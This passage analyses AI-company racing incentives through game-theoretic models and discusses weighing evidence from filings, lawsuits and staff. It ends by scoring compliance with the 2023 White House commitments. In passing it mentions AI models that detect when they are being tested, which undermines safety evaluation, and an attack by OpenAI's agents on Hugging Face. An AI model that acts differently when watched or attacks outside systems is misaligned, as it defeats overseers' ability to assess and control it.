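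In one of the paper's examples, the companies divide a prize into shares that can depend on their capabilities. If the shares don't depend on capability, both bounds are about 1.0 units of technology. If they depend on it moderately, the lower bound is about 1.9 and the upper bound about 3.5. Competing companies can therefore push the frontier much further than a monopolist would, but they still stop without an enforcer if they can observe each other.

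### A worked case: stop now or never

A simpler case shows when a company moves from a competitive dilemma to an assurance problem. Each of two companies must decide today whether to stop for good or continue forever, without seeing the other's choice. This case is not in *Racing to Ruin* and its numbers are invented, but it uses a profit function from that paper:

profit = exp(a × own technology − b × rival's technology)

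Let a = 0.04, b = 0.05 and the discount rate r = 0.05. Technology starts at zero, so profit starts at 1, and technology advances by one unit a year. Each year of development raises a company's profit by about 4% and lowers its rival's by about 5%. While either company continues development, both face a constant hazard λ. The table gives the present value of a company's future profits.

| The company | Its rival | Value to the company | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.30 |
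| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops | Stops | 1/r | 20 | 20 |
| Continues | Stops | 1/(r + λ − a) | 33.3 | 3.2 |
| Stops | Continues | 1/(r + λ + b) | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| Continues | Continues | 1/(r + λ − a + b) | 12.5 | 2.8 |

At a hazard of 0.02, or about a 2% chance of disaster each year, the company does better by continuing whether or not its rival stops. It gets 33.3 instead of 20 if the rival stops, and 12.5 instead of 8.3 if the rival continues. This is a competitive dilemma because each company would get 20 if both stopped but gets only 12.5 if both race.

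At a hazard of 0.30, or about a 26% chance of disaster each year, the company faces an assurance problem. It prefers to stop if its rival stops (20 versus 3.2), but still prefers to continue if its rival continues (2.8 versus 2.5).

The change comes where λ equals a, which here means a hazard of 4% a year. The harm from a rival's progress, b, affects how much a company loses by being left behind, but it doesn't affect where the change comes. That depends on how the danger compares with the rate at which a company's own development raises its profits. If better models alone doubled a company's profits in a year, a would be about 0.7, and the company would prefer to stop when its rival had stopped only if it put the chance of disaster within a year above 50%. Few people who run AI companies seem to think the chance is that high. Fast growth therefore makes a competitive dilemma more likely,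 and slower growth could turn the same company's position into an assurance problem even if its leaders' views didn't change.

Two companies with the same products and finances can also be in different situations because they disagree about the hazard. If one puts it at 2% a year and the other at 10%, only the second would stop if its rival had stopped. This makes it harder to tell whether competition or conviction explains a company's behavior, because its leader's beliefs about risk help determine how the company responds to competition.

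In an assurance problem, a company also needs some confidence that its rival will stop. At a hazard of 0.05, just above the level where the problem becomes one of assurance, it should stop only if it thinks its rival is at least 42% likely to stop. At a hazard of 0.30, 2% is enough because the gain from stopping together is so large. Coordination is therefore hardest at moderate levels of danger, where the companies would like to stop together but lose a lot if they misjudge each other.

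The example's assumption that b is larger than a favours stopping, because it makes both companies better off stopping together even if there is no danger, like two firms in an advertising war. If b were 0.03, then at any hazard below 1% a year both would prefer racing to stopping, and there would be no dilemma.

### Seeing a rival stop, and trusting it to

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a company learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the company that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, neither company benefits from stopping first, and both may race forever even though this makes an eventual disaster certain.

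In the version with a constant hazard above a, the longest average delay at which stopping first is still worthwhile is (λ − a + b)/(r × a). The numbers from the worked case give 30 years at a hazard of 0.05 and 155 years at 0.30. No AI company could hide a stop for that long. Slow detection on its own therefore looks like a weak explanation of why companies race, at least if they think the danger is high and expect a rational rival to follow them.

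With faster detection, each company is also tempted to let its rival stop first. A company that waits for proof that its rival has stopped ends up with the better technology, so each may hold out for a while. Economists call this a war of attrition. When detection is fast enough, every equilibrium still ends in a stop, and the frontier passes the upper bound by a distance that, on average, shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

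Companies' doubts about each other do more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company may be the type that never stops racing. If the companies think this is likely enough, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, rational companies stop immediately in one equilibrium and never stop in another. At high levels of trust, the probability that two rational companies race forever has an upper limit, which falls as trust grows.

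At low levels of trust, faster detection can make matters worse. In one of the paper's numerical examples, each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. When news of a stop takes more than 2.3 periods on average, the companies can still stop together, because waiting for proof is so risky. With a shorter delay, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so they no longer stop together. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 periods. Between those two delays, every equilibrium ends in disaster. The exact figures depend on a very high hazard, but they are a reason to doubt that every improvement in monitoring helps.

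### When companies can pause and resume

AI companies can usually resume after a pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) therefore lets two companies choose any speed from zero to full at any time. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate, and danger arises only when the AI frontier is ahead of it. The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves by staying level with safety knowledge.

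If the hazard is low compared with the gains from development, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. If the hazard is high, the companies can sustain restraint, and unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium. At levels in between, both are equilibria, so the theory cannot predict which will occur, and neither outcome would count against it. It makes a firm prediction only when we know that the hazard is clearly low or clearly high. Faster progress on safety and more patient companies both make restraint easier to sustain.

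In the model's equilibrium with restraint, when the leading company pauses, the follower keeps racing until it catches up, and only then slows down. The follower also keeps racing in the equilibrium without restraint, so racing at this stage doesn't show that it has refused to cooperate, and the useful evidence is what it does once it has caught up.

Companies also use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay before a company's progress becomes visible, earns money or creates danger. At intermediate levels of hazard, companies can sustain restraint only if the delay is short, because a long delay lets one company build a large secret lead before its rival can respond. If the hazard is low enough, they cannot sustain restraint even with a very short delay, whereas if it is high enough, they can do so even with a long one.

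This is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found about information. In their model, a team that learns its rival is close behind can respond only by cutting safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company that learns its rival has secretly sped up can respond by racing too, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from speeding up. Whether disclosing capabilities helps therefore depends on whether companies can still change course afterward.

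### How much a common rule could slow a race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate the size of the gap between racing and coordination. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each devote a fixed share of their computing capacity to making models more capable. Moving faster brings profits sooner and makes a company more likely to win a commercial prize, but it leaves less time for safety research.

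Racing companies get through this period in 18 months. They would take 69 months under a common rule, meaning one limit that binds every developer. The rule is chosen to maximise the companies' joint profits, so it doesn't account for harm to anyone else.

Two forces make the racing companies depart from the common rule. The first is the contest, in which a company that speeds up takes some of its rivals' chance of the prize, but nobody's chance improves if they all speed up together. The second is the shared hazard. A disaster started by one company destroys the value of all three, but each company counts only a third of the danger it adds. Gan removes these forces one at a time.

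| Situation | Computing capacity spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| No contest, each counts a third of its own hazard | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest remains, each counts all of its own hazard | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The probability is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers it by 63 points, so the contest seems to explain 91% of the gap. If Gan removes the neglected hazard first, the probability falls from 75% to 33%, and the contest explains only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

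The order matters because the two forces multiply. A company that counts only a third of the danger needs only a third of the usual reward to accept it, so every reward for speed, including the prize, becomes three times as tempting. Quoting the 91% alone would therefore be misleading.

The inputs matter even more than the order. Gan assumes the 50% research share and then fits the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose it. The 18 months and the 75% probability come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. At 50% research and such a high risk, one more month of delay would remove a lot of danger, and the contest is the only part of the model left to adjust to explain why the companies refuse it. As Gan acknowledges, these inputs largely determine in advance how much of the model's incentive to race comes from the contest.

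The companies may instead think the danger is much lower. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the average share that the contest explains falls to 44%. Below about 12%, impatience and the neglected hazard would push companies past the 50% research share even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a probability of 5% to 10%, though those were not estimates for a full-speed takeoff. An executive who agreed with the median researcher might race for reasons that have little to do with the prize.

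Capability research also nearly stops in the 69-month case. The research share is only 0.06%, and the companies get through the takeoff period only because the model assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months. A rule that could delay arrival by at most a year seems easier to imagine. It would lengthen the period to 30 months and lower the probability of catastrophe to 47%.

Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. If the first company cuts its share only to 10%, the other two cut theirs only to 46%. The White House Accord doesn't slow the race in the model, because it leaves each company free to choose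 its speed.

Open publication has a much larger effect. If every company published its capability findings immediately and completely, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. A company that did more research would then bring forward everyone's profits and everyone's danger, and it would weigh the two as it would under a rule that bound every company. The companies would therefore choose the coordinated pace without anyone enforcing it.

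Real publication differs greatly from this. A company that publishes after six months still has a six-month lead, and it can keep its most valuable findings to itself. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who can use published findings too. The result is a poor guide to what happens when a company releases an AI model openly, but it does suggest that the common worry that publication speeds everyone up doesn't account for how much publication reduces the reward for being first.

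### Whether more competitors make a race worse

In Armstrong and colleagues' model without information, each extra team lowers safety. Similarly, in Gan's model, two companies spend 11% of their computing capacity on capability research, three spend 50%, and four or more spend the maximum of 95%. These large jumps come from the calibration, but spending rises with the number of companies because each one bears a smaller part of the total danger and has more rivals to take the prize from.

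This assumes that each extra company makes the others' work less dangerous, so that the total hazard at a given research share stays the same. If each company instead brings its own fixed hazard, research shares can fall as companies enter. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which cover up to five companies.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the industry has a fixed pool of resources, splitting it among more companies moves resources from safety to speed and makes a disaster more likely if someone reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI). A company can expect to gain from reaching AGI if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, companies still race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

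Giving each company more resources always brings the expected arrival forward, but it can raise or lower the danger, depending on whether the industry is above or below the critical number. A forecast that more resources mean more danger would therefore be wrong in some markets.

Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about competitors. In Polborn's 2025 model, each company chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and the least restricted one determines the danger for everyone. Two companies are worse than one, but adding more makes companies less reckless in equilibrium if the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. The more rivals a company has, the less it improves its chance of winning by loosening its restrictions slightly.

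The models' predictions differ partly because they describe different kinds of entry. A newcomer that hires researchers away from OpenAI and rents scarce chips fits the assumption of a fixed pool of resources, whereas Alibaba's Qwen brings most of its own. The models' measures of danger also differ. After a rival enters, each developer could restrict its AI models more tightly, as Polborn predicts, while the total risk still rises because there are more developers.

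### Predictions that could be checked

If a developer lets outside evaluators confirm its pauses within days, rivals that think the danger is high and trust the developer reasonably well should pause sooner after a confirmed pause than after an unconfirmed one of the same length. It would count against this prediction if a close rival that has called the danger severe kept training at the same rate after a confirmed pause. *Racing to Ruin* suggests that where trust is low, companies will increasingly promise to stop as soon as they have proof that the others have stopped, but none will stop first. The models predict that better verification won't change the pace of companies facing low hazard.

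To test the effect of the number of competitors, we would compare how long the leaders test their models before and after a new company catches up with them. Armstrong and colleagues' model and Gan's baseline suggest that testing time should fall, while Polborn's model suggests that it should hold steady or rise if there were already at least two leaders. However, a technical advance that lets the newcomer catch up may also help the leaders finish testing sooner. A merger, or a competitor leaving the race because of an unrelated lawsuit, would be a cleaner test.

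The models differ most clearly on what rivals do when one company holds back.

| Model | What a rival does |
| --- | --- |
| Stop now or never, hazard below a | Continues as before |
| Stop now or never, hazard above a | Stops too, if it expects the restraint to last |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, equilibrium with restraint | Races if it is behind, and slows down once it has caught up |
| Gan, large cut by one of three companies | Slows down part of the way |

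Gan's model predicts more precisely how rivals respond to small cuts. They slow down only if the prize is more than a certain multiple of what each company keeps whether it wins or loses, and they speed up if it is less. That multiple is 3 with three companies, 8 with four and 15 with five. So as more developers reach the frontier, a company that slightly delays a model should more often see its rivals bring theirs forward. Researchers could check this against release dates, but a rival's original schedule is usually secret, and a rival that moves a launch by two weeks may have had other reasons.

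## Gathering evidence from companies that keep secrets

A developer's launch dates are public, but its original schedule, the length of its tests and its reasons for a delay usually aren't. Outsiders piece these together from documents and from people, most of whom have their own reasons for talking. It helps to ask first whether a claim would harm whoever made it if it were false. Such a claim deserves more weight than one that anyone could make without risk.

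### What a false statement would cost

| Source | Cost of a false statement | What it can reveal | Who chooses what outsiders see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securities filing | Investors can sue for their losses | Revenue, contracts, control of the board, incidents that matter to shareholders | The company and its lawyers, within the regulator's rules |
| Sworn testimony and court exhibits | Perjury charges, or penalties for forging or hiding documents | Internal disputes, drafts, reasons for a decision | The two sides' lawyers and the judge |
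| Reports required by law | Fines of up to $1 million in California and $3 million in New York | Incidents, safety frameworks, summaries of catastrophic risk | Legislators set the topics, the company writes, and the state keeps some reports confidential |
| System card | Lost trust, and in California a fine if it misleads about catastrophic risk | Test results and safeguards | The company |
| Outside investigator's report | The investigator's reputation | What happened in an incident | The company, through the access it grants, then the investigator |
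| Staff statement | Reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit | Disagreement and pressure inside the company | Whoever decides to speak |
| Leak | Little for an unnamed source, more for the reporter | Plans, drafts and finances | The leaker |
| Executive's essay | Embarrassment | A public position to compare with later conduct | The executive |

Companies face far greater potential liability for false statements in securities filings than in safety reports. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can recover their losses, up to the offering price, if the registration statement was false or incomplete on something important. They don't have to show that the company meant to mislead them. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced its offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, so claims could in theory reach $81 billion. Actual settlements are far smaller, but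 the $3 million at stake for safety reports is still hardly comparable.

The ranking works better for single statements than for whole documents. A securities filing contains many sentences that could never turn out to be false, and a leaked document can be one that its author had strong reasons to get right. The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, treats the figures as "reported, not filed", which seems right. The accounts show an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, and close to half of the $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. These figures should be more useful than an executive's description of the partnership to anyone who thinks that developers give way to whoever controls their resources.

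Outside investigators could move up the ranking. An investigator such as METR, a nonprofit that examined the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, now depends on the company for access. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reports that in September Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access to models as Anthropic's employees, with freedom to report incidents, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. If both companies keep their word, outsiders may see for the first time how long testing takes.

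### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June 2026. Reporters had seen a 261-page version by the end of September, and the company published the document on 26 October. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) notes that the company added third-quarter figures a week later. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) reports that the October version ran to 335 pages, with 93 about risks, while SpaceX used 38 pages to describe its risks.

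The 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing have a legal purpose, though much of the press also treated them as a confession. John Coffee, a securities-law scholar at Columbia, told Hindustan Times that disclosing a risk limits Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if a disaster occurs. A company may be held liable for omitting a risk but loses almost nothing by listing too many. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

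Anthropic risked little by making its most quoted warning, that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No event could prove the warning false, and it protects the company if something goes wrong. It could have frightened investors away, but they had heard it before. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

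A specific admission describes something that has happened or is happening, with a number, a date or a name that someone could check. For example, Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceX over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Months earlier, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* had noted that a competitor's registration statement disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract. If the competitor was SpaceX, as seems likely, both parties have described their dealings in documents that investors could sue over, which makes the deal among the best-supported facts about frontier developers.

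At the other extreme, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes a sentence that any company with a mission could write: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". The passages that matter most for explaining Anthropic's conduct fall somewhere between these extremes.

**Rivals' safety measures.** Anthropic warns that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. As reported, the warning names no rival and no missing measure, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI or Google DeepMind takes less care. Anthropic also writes that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business. This is also a cautionary warning, but it gives a reason to care about rivals' safety that most models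 of an AI race leave out. In those models, a rival's disaster hurts a company only if it destroys everyone's profits, but a much smaller accident could hurt the company through backlash and regulation.

Anthropic writes that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* takes this as an acknowledgement that the company is holding itself back. The quoted claim is weaker than that, because "could" allows for the possibility that the measures haven't slowed Anthropic so far.

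Mowshowitz's reading that Anthropic will slow only with the industry also remains a lead until someone checks it against the passage in the filing. If Anthropic has told investors that it won't slow alone, that is a costly statement of at least half the preference that defines an assurance problem. If it has only warned that slowing alone might fail to reduce the danger and might harm the business, it remains free to slow anyway. Mowshowitz's reading agrees with Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called for regulation and, until that arrives, voluntary cooperation between developers under a legal waiver. But the essay is a weaker source than the filing and doesn't settle what Anthropic has told investors.

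**Falling behind.** Mowshowitz also reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless its models come to improve their successors. Companies often warn that they will suffer if their plans fail, so the wording matters here too. Harder evidence comes from TechCentral.ie, which reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old.

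That number is relevant to whether Anthropic faces a competitive dilemma, which depends largely on how fast new models raise its profits. When a new Claude comes out, many customers move to it from the old one, but would have kept paying for the old one without it. So the number doesn't show that a six-month delay would cost Anthropic 80% of its revenue. To estimate the cost of a delay, we would need to know how many customers would have left for a competitor.

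Falling somewhat behind seems to have slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter without reducing its existing revenue. Revenue grew 45% from the previous quarter, down from 145% growth in the second quarter, and Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to Claude losing ground to other companies' models. The evidence is rough, because he also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and Anthropic cut the price of one of its main models by 20% in September.

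The drafts may be more revealing than the final text. *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anyone can therefore compare Anthropic's June draft with what it told investors in October, after Amodei had called for a slowdown.

Anthropic may have softened a passage about models that can tell when someone is testing them. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company wrote in the leaked draft that this severely limits its ability to judge how safe the models are. Nolan found a milder sentence in the published version, that the company's ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline". These may be separate passages that both remain in the published version. If Anthropic replaced one with the other,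 the SEC's letters to the company might help show who wanted the change. The SEC normally publishes such letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which here means mid-December at the earliest.

Filings are also written for investors, which determines much of what goes into them. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing covers little about the risks to everyone else. The time spent on testing, for instance, belongs in a prospectus only if it could move the share price. Now that Anthropic is listed, it has to report every quarter, so it will keep making costly statements about its business. OpenAI has also filed a confidential draft, but Altman has said that listing this year would be ill-advised. For now, outsiders know more about Anthropic's finances than about OpenAI's, and a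 comparison of the two should allow for that.

### The record in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it in 2024 over its change from a nonprofit into a business. The case made public what the founders had written to one another when they didn't expect anyone else to read it, which no securities filing contains.

In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should get there first. This suggests that beliefs about a race shaped the company from the start, rather than arising only later from commercial pressure. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that the structure under discussion could give him absolute control over a future AI. The founders feared each other's power as well as a rival's, so an explanation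 that treats the early OpenAI as a single player with one goal would miss the dispute that split it.

Sutskever's testimony in October 2025 points to distrust inside OpenAI as a reason the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Many people had guessed that the reason was a dangerous technical breakthrough. Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, which accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another, and that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic within days of the dismissal. The testimony doesn't rule out that worries about safety made the distrust matter more.

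Sworn testimony can still rest on hearsay. Sutskever acknowledged that much of his material came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and that he had not checked all of it with the people concerned. His testimony is strong evidence of what he told the board, but weaker evidence of what Altman did.

The documents that come out in a lawsuit also depend on the legal claims. Musk's claims were about promises, money and corporate form, so his lawyers had little reason to ask how long OpenAI tested its models. Each side then quotes selectively from genuine documents. OpenAI published a 2016 exchange in which Musk agreed that the company could share less of its science as it got closer to building AI. Musk's lawyers quoted private diary entries in which Greg Brockman worried that taking the nonprofit away from Musk would be wrong, and OpenAI responded with longer extracts that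 it said gave the context. A researcher should read the whole exhibit where it is public, and should not treat the absence of emails about safety testing as a sign that nobody sent any.

### What staff can say, and to whom

Employees know things that may never be written down, such as whether testers asked for another week and what answer they got. However, the employees who talk are not a random sample of the employees with this knowledge.

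In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 prominent researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and others from universities. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use. Outsiders could check this prediction about disclosure. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 about how they use Claude. The staff had some reason to answer favorably, because their employer was asking about its own product. Neither study was designed to show how a company decides to release or delay a model.

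Even a large survey can be unreliable if many people don't respond. Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers answer a question about testing, and 140 of them, or 70%, think the company rushed its last model. The true figure for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 14%, if everyone who didn't answer disagrees, to 94%, if they all agree. The survey alone can't narrow that range, and people who fear losing their jobs or their company shares may be the least likely to answer.

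Confidentiality agreements further discourage employees from speaking. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested equity unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former staff from the promise. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names.

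The law has since improved, but it helps regulators get evidence more than it helps researchers. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not protect engineers outside that group or safety testers who go to the press. Since August 2026, whistleblower protection in the European Union has also covered reports of AI Act breaches. Anthropic's stock market listing gives its employees added federal protection if they report suspected securities fraud, which could include lying to investors about safety. Most of what these employees report will stay with the authorities, at least until a case reaches court.

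Some staff speak publicly anyway. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that the companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Dagens PS reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, backed him, while the computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that such posts might partly be marketing ahead of the companies' stock market listings.

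Hall's suspicion is less plausible when someone resigns, because they would be giving up their job to advertise a former employer. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right about what the companies will do, since he gave up the same job whether his claim was true or false. The same applies to the employees who risked their careers by signing a public letter in July 2026.

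### Combining the sources

A simple record for each claim prevents most of the common mistakes.

1. Write down the claim in its maker's own words, with the date of the statement and the date of the event.
2. Trace it to the person or document where it started. Reports with the same origin count as one source.
3. Note what the maker would lose if the claim were false, and would gain if people believed it.
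4. Look for confirmation from someone who did not rely on the same origin and who wants something different.
5. Judge separately whether the event happened and why it happened.

Exact wording matters because figures that seem contradictory may measure different things. TechCentral.ie puts Anthropic's computing commitments at no less than $417 billion, Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) gives $518 billion from the leaked draft, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. The totals differ partly because some include contracts that Anthropic could still cancel.

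It is easy to overlook when news reports share a source. Four reports came from the leaked draft. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* and The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, both published in Singapore, are the same Reuters analysis. The reports in the Los Angeles Times and Dagens PS also relied on Reuters for much of their content. Suppose that a report like this is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. Someone who starts at even odds and treats the four reports as independent ends up at 81 to one, or about 99%, while someone who counts them as one source ends up at three to one, or 75%.

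Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 shows why evidence for an event needs to be judged separately from evidence for its motive. In September, The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* cited three unnamed people who said that the company was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Amodei had just published an essay calling for a slowdown. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the essay, so the sources were right that a release was under discussion. They could still have been wrong about the reason, and they may have been investors or others with an interest in how Anthropic looked compared with OpenAI.

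According to Dagens PS, Anthropic said at the launch that its call to slow down was largely about future models that could fully automate AI research, not about models like Opus 5.5. This may be true, but a company that had released the model to win customers back would say the same. The revenue figures in the registration statement are more reliable evidence. They show that Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to keep releasing models, but not why it chose 22 September. An internal schedule that already had that date before Astra came out on 3 September would rule out Astra's success as the reason for the timing.

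## Scoring whether companies keep their promises

It is easier to find out whether a company kept a promise than why it released a model on a particular day, because a promise is written down and usually has a date. But AI developers word most of their promises loosely. Someone has to turn them into yes-or-no questions, so a company's score depends partly on who wrote the questions.

The best-studied set of promises dates from 2023. In July of that year Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

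- attack their own models to find dangerous flaws, which the industry calls red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who copies them can use to run the model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can do and how they tested them
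- do research on risks to society
- help apply AI to society's greatest challenges

The White House set no penalty for breaking these promises and no procedure for checking them. The administration that obtained them left office in January 2025, but its successor did not cancel them.

### From eight promises to 480 marks

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the original wording. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, giving 480 marks of 1 or 0. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analyses. Two of them separately marked every indicator and gave a supporting quotation, and all four discussed any disagreements. A 1 means that they found enough public evidence that the company had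 done what it promised, and a 0 means only that they didn't find it.

One of the 30 indicators comes from the promise to protect model weights, which includes limiting access "to those whose job function requires it". To pass, a company had to restrict access to the weights themselves, not just to data or code. OpenAI got a 1 because it had described AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic had described access management tools in its safety framework but hadn't tied them specifically to weights, so it got a 0.

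Anthropic may still have had the tighter controls. It earned a mark on a neighbouring indicator partly for two-party controls designed to protect its weights. A more generous grader could have counted those controls as a limit on access, while a stricter one could have questioned whether OpenAI had stated in writing that only staff who need the weights can reach them.

OpenAI came first with 25 marks out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic had 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22, followed by Amazon and Meta with 20 each. Apple came last with four. The average was 52% or 53%, depending on the version of the paper. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

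Grading error could explain the order among the leaders, but the gap between them and Apple is too large for that. The two graders agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. However, about half of all the marks were 1s, so two people marking at random in that proportion would have agreed about half the time. Correcting for this gives roughly 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which statisticians usually call moderate. The graders disagreed on about seven marks per company, while one mark separates OpenAI from Anthropic, Anthropic from Google, and Google from Microsoft.

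### How the counting changes the result

The 30 indicators count equally, so commitments with more indicators have a larger effect on the total score. Public reporting has seven, while rewarding outsiders who report flaws has two. Weighting the eight commitments equally instead moves Microsoft ahead of Google.

| Company | 30 indicators weighted equally | Eight commitments weighted equally | Public reporting only |
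| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 85% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 77% | 100% |
| Google | 77% | 72% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 74% | 71% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 42% | 86% |

Scores also depend on the number of questions. Three indicators cover the protection of model weights: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on access. No company passed all three, five passed at least one, and the average score was 17%. If a single question had asked whether a company protects its weights, the average would have been 0% if the grader required all three measures and 31% if the grader accepted any one of them.

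Scorers also have to decide how to mark a promise that doesn't apply to a company. Anthropic had no model that produced sound or images, so it got all four marks for watermarking by default. Without those four indicators it would have had 20 marks out of 26, or 77%, the same as Google. The published version of the paper gives the average for protecting weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference is exactly three marks, which is the number Palantir gets by default in the detailed tables because it doesn't build frontier models. The 17% instead counts Palantir among the eleven companies that got no marks for protecting weights.

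### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul commitments

Promises with a deadline should be the easiest to check. In the White House commitment on public reporting, companies agreed to publish a report on each significant new model they release to the public, including the safety tests they ran. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025 without such a report. On 16 April it published a short model card summarizing the model's abilities and tests.

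Whether Google was late depends on what counts as a release. The card came 22 days after the model became publicly available in March, but Google labelled that version experimental and did not declare the model generally available until 17 June, two months after the card. March seems the better release date to use, because the promise was about public releases and people outside the company could already use and misuse the model. If a label could postpone the report, a company could delay it indefinitely by keeping the model "experimental".

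To check a case like this, a researcher needs the date of the promise, the day the public could first use the model, and the date of every version of the document. The researcher also needs to know what each version contained, because a company can meet a deadline with a thin first version and add the test results later. Archived copies of the company's web pages help, because companies edit and replace these documents.

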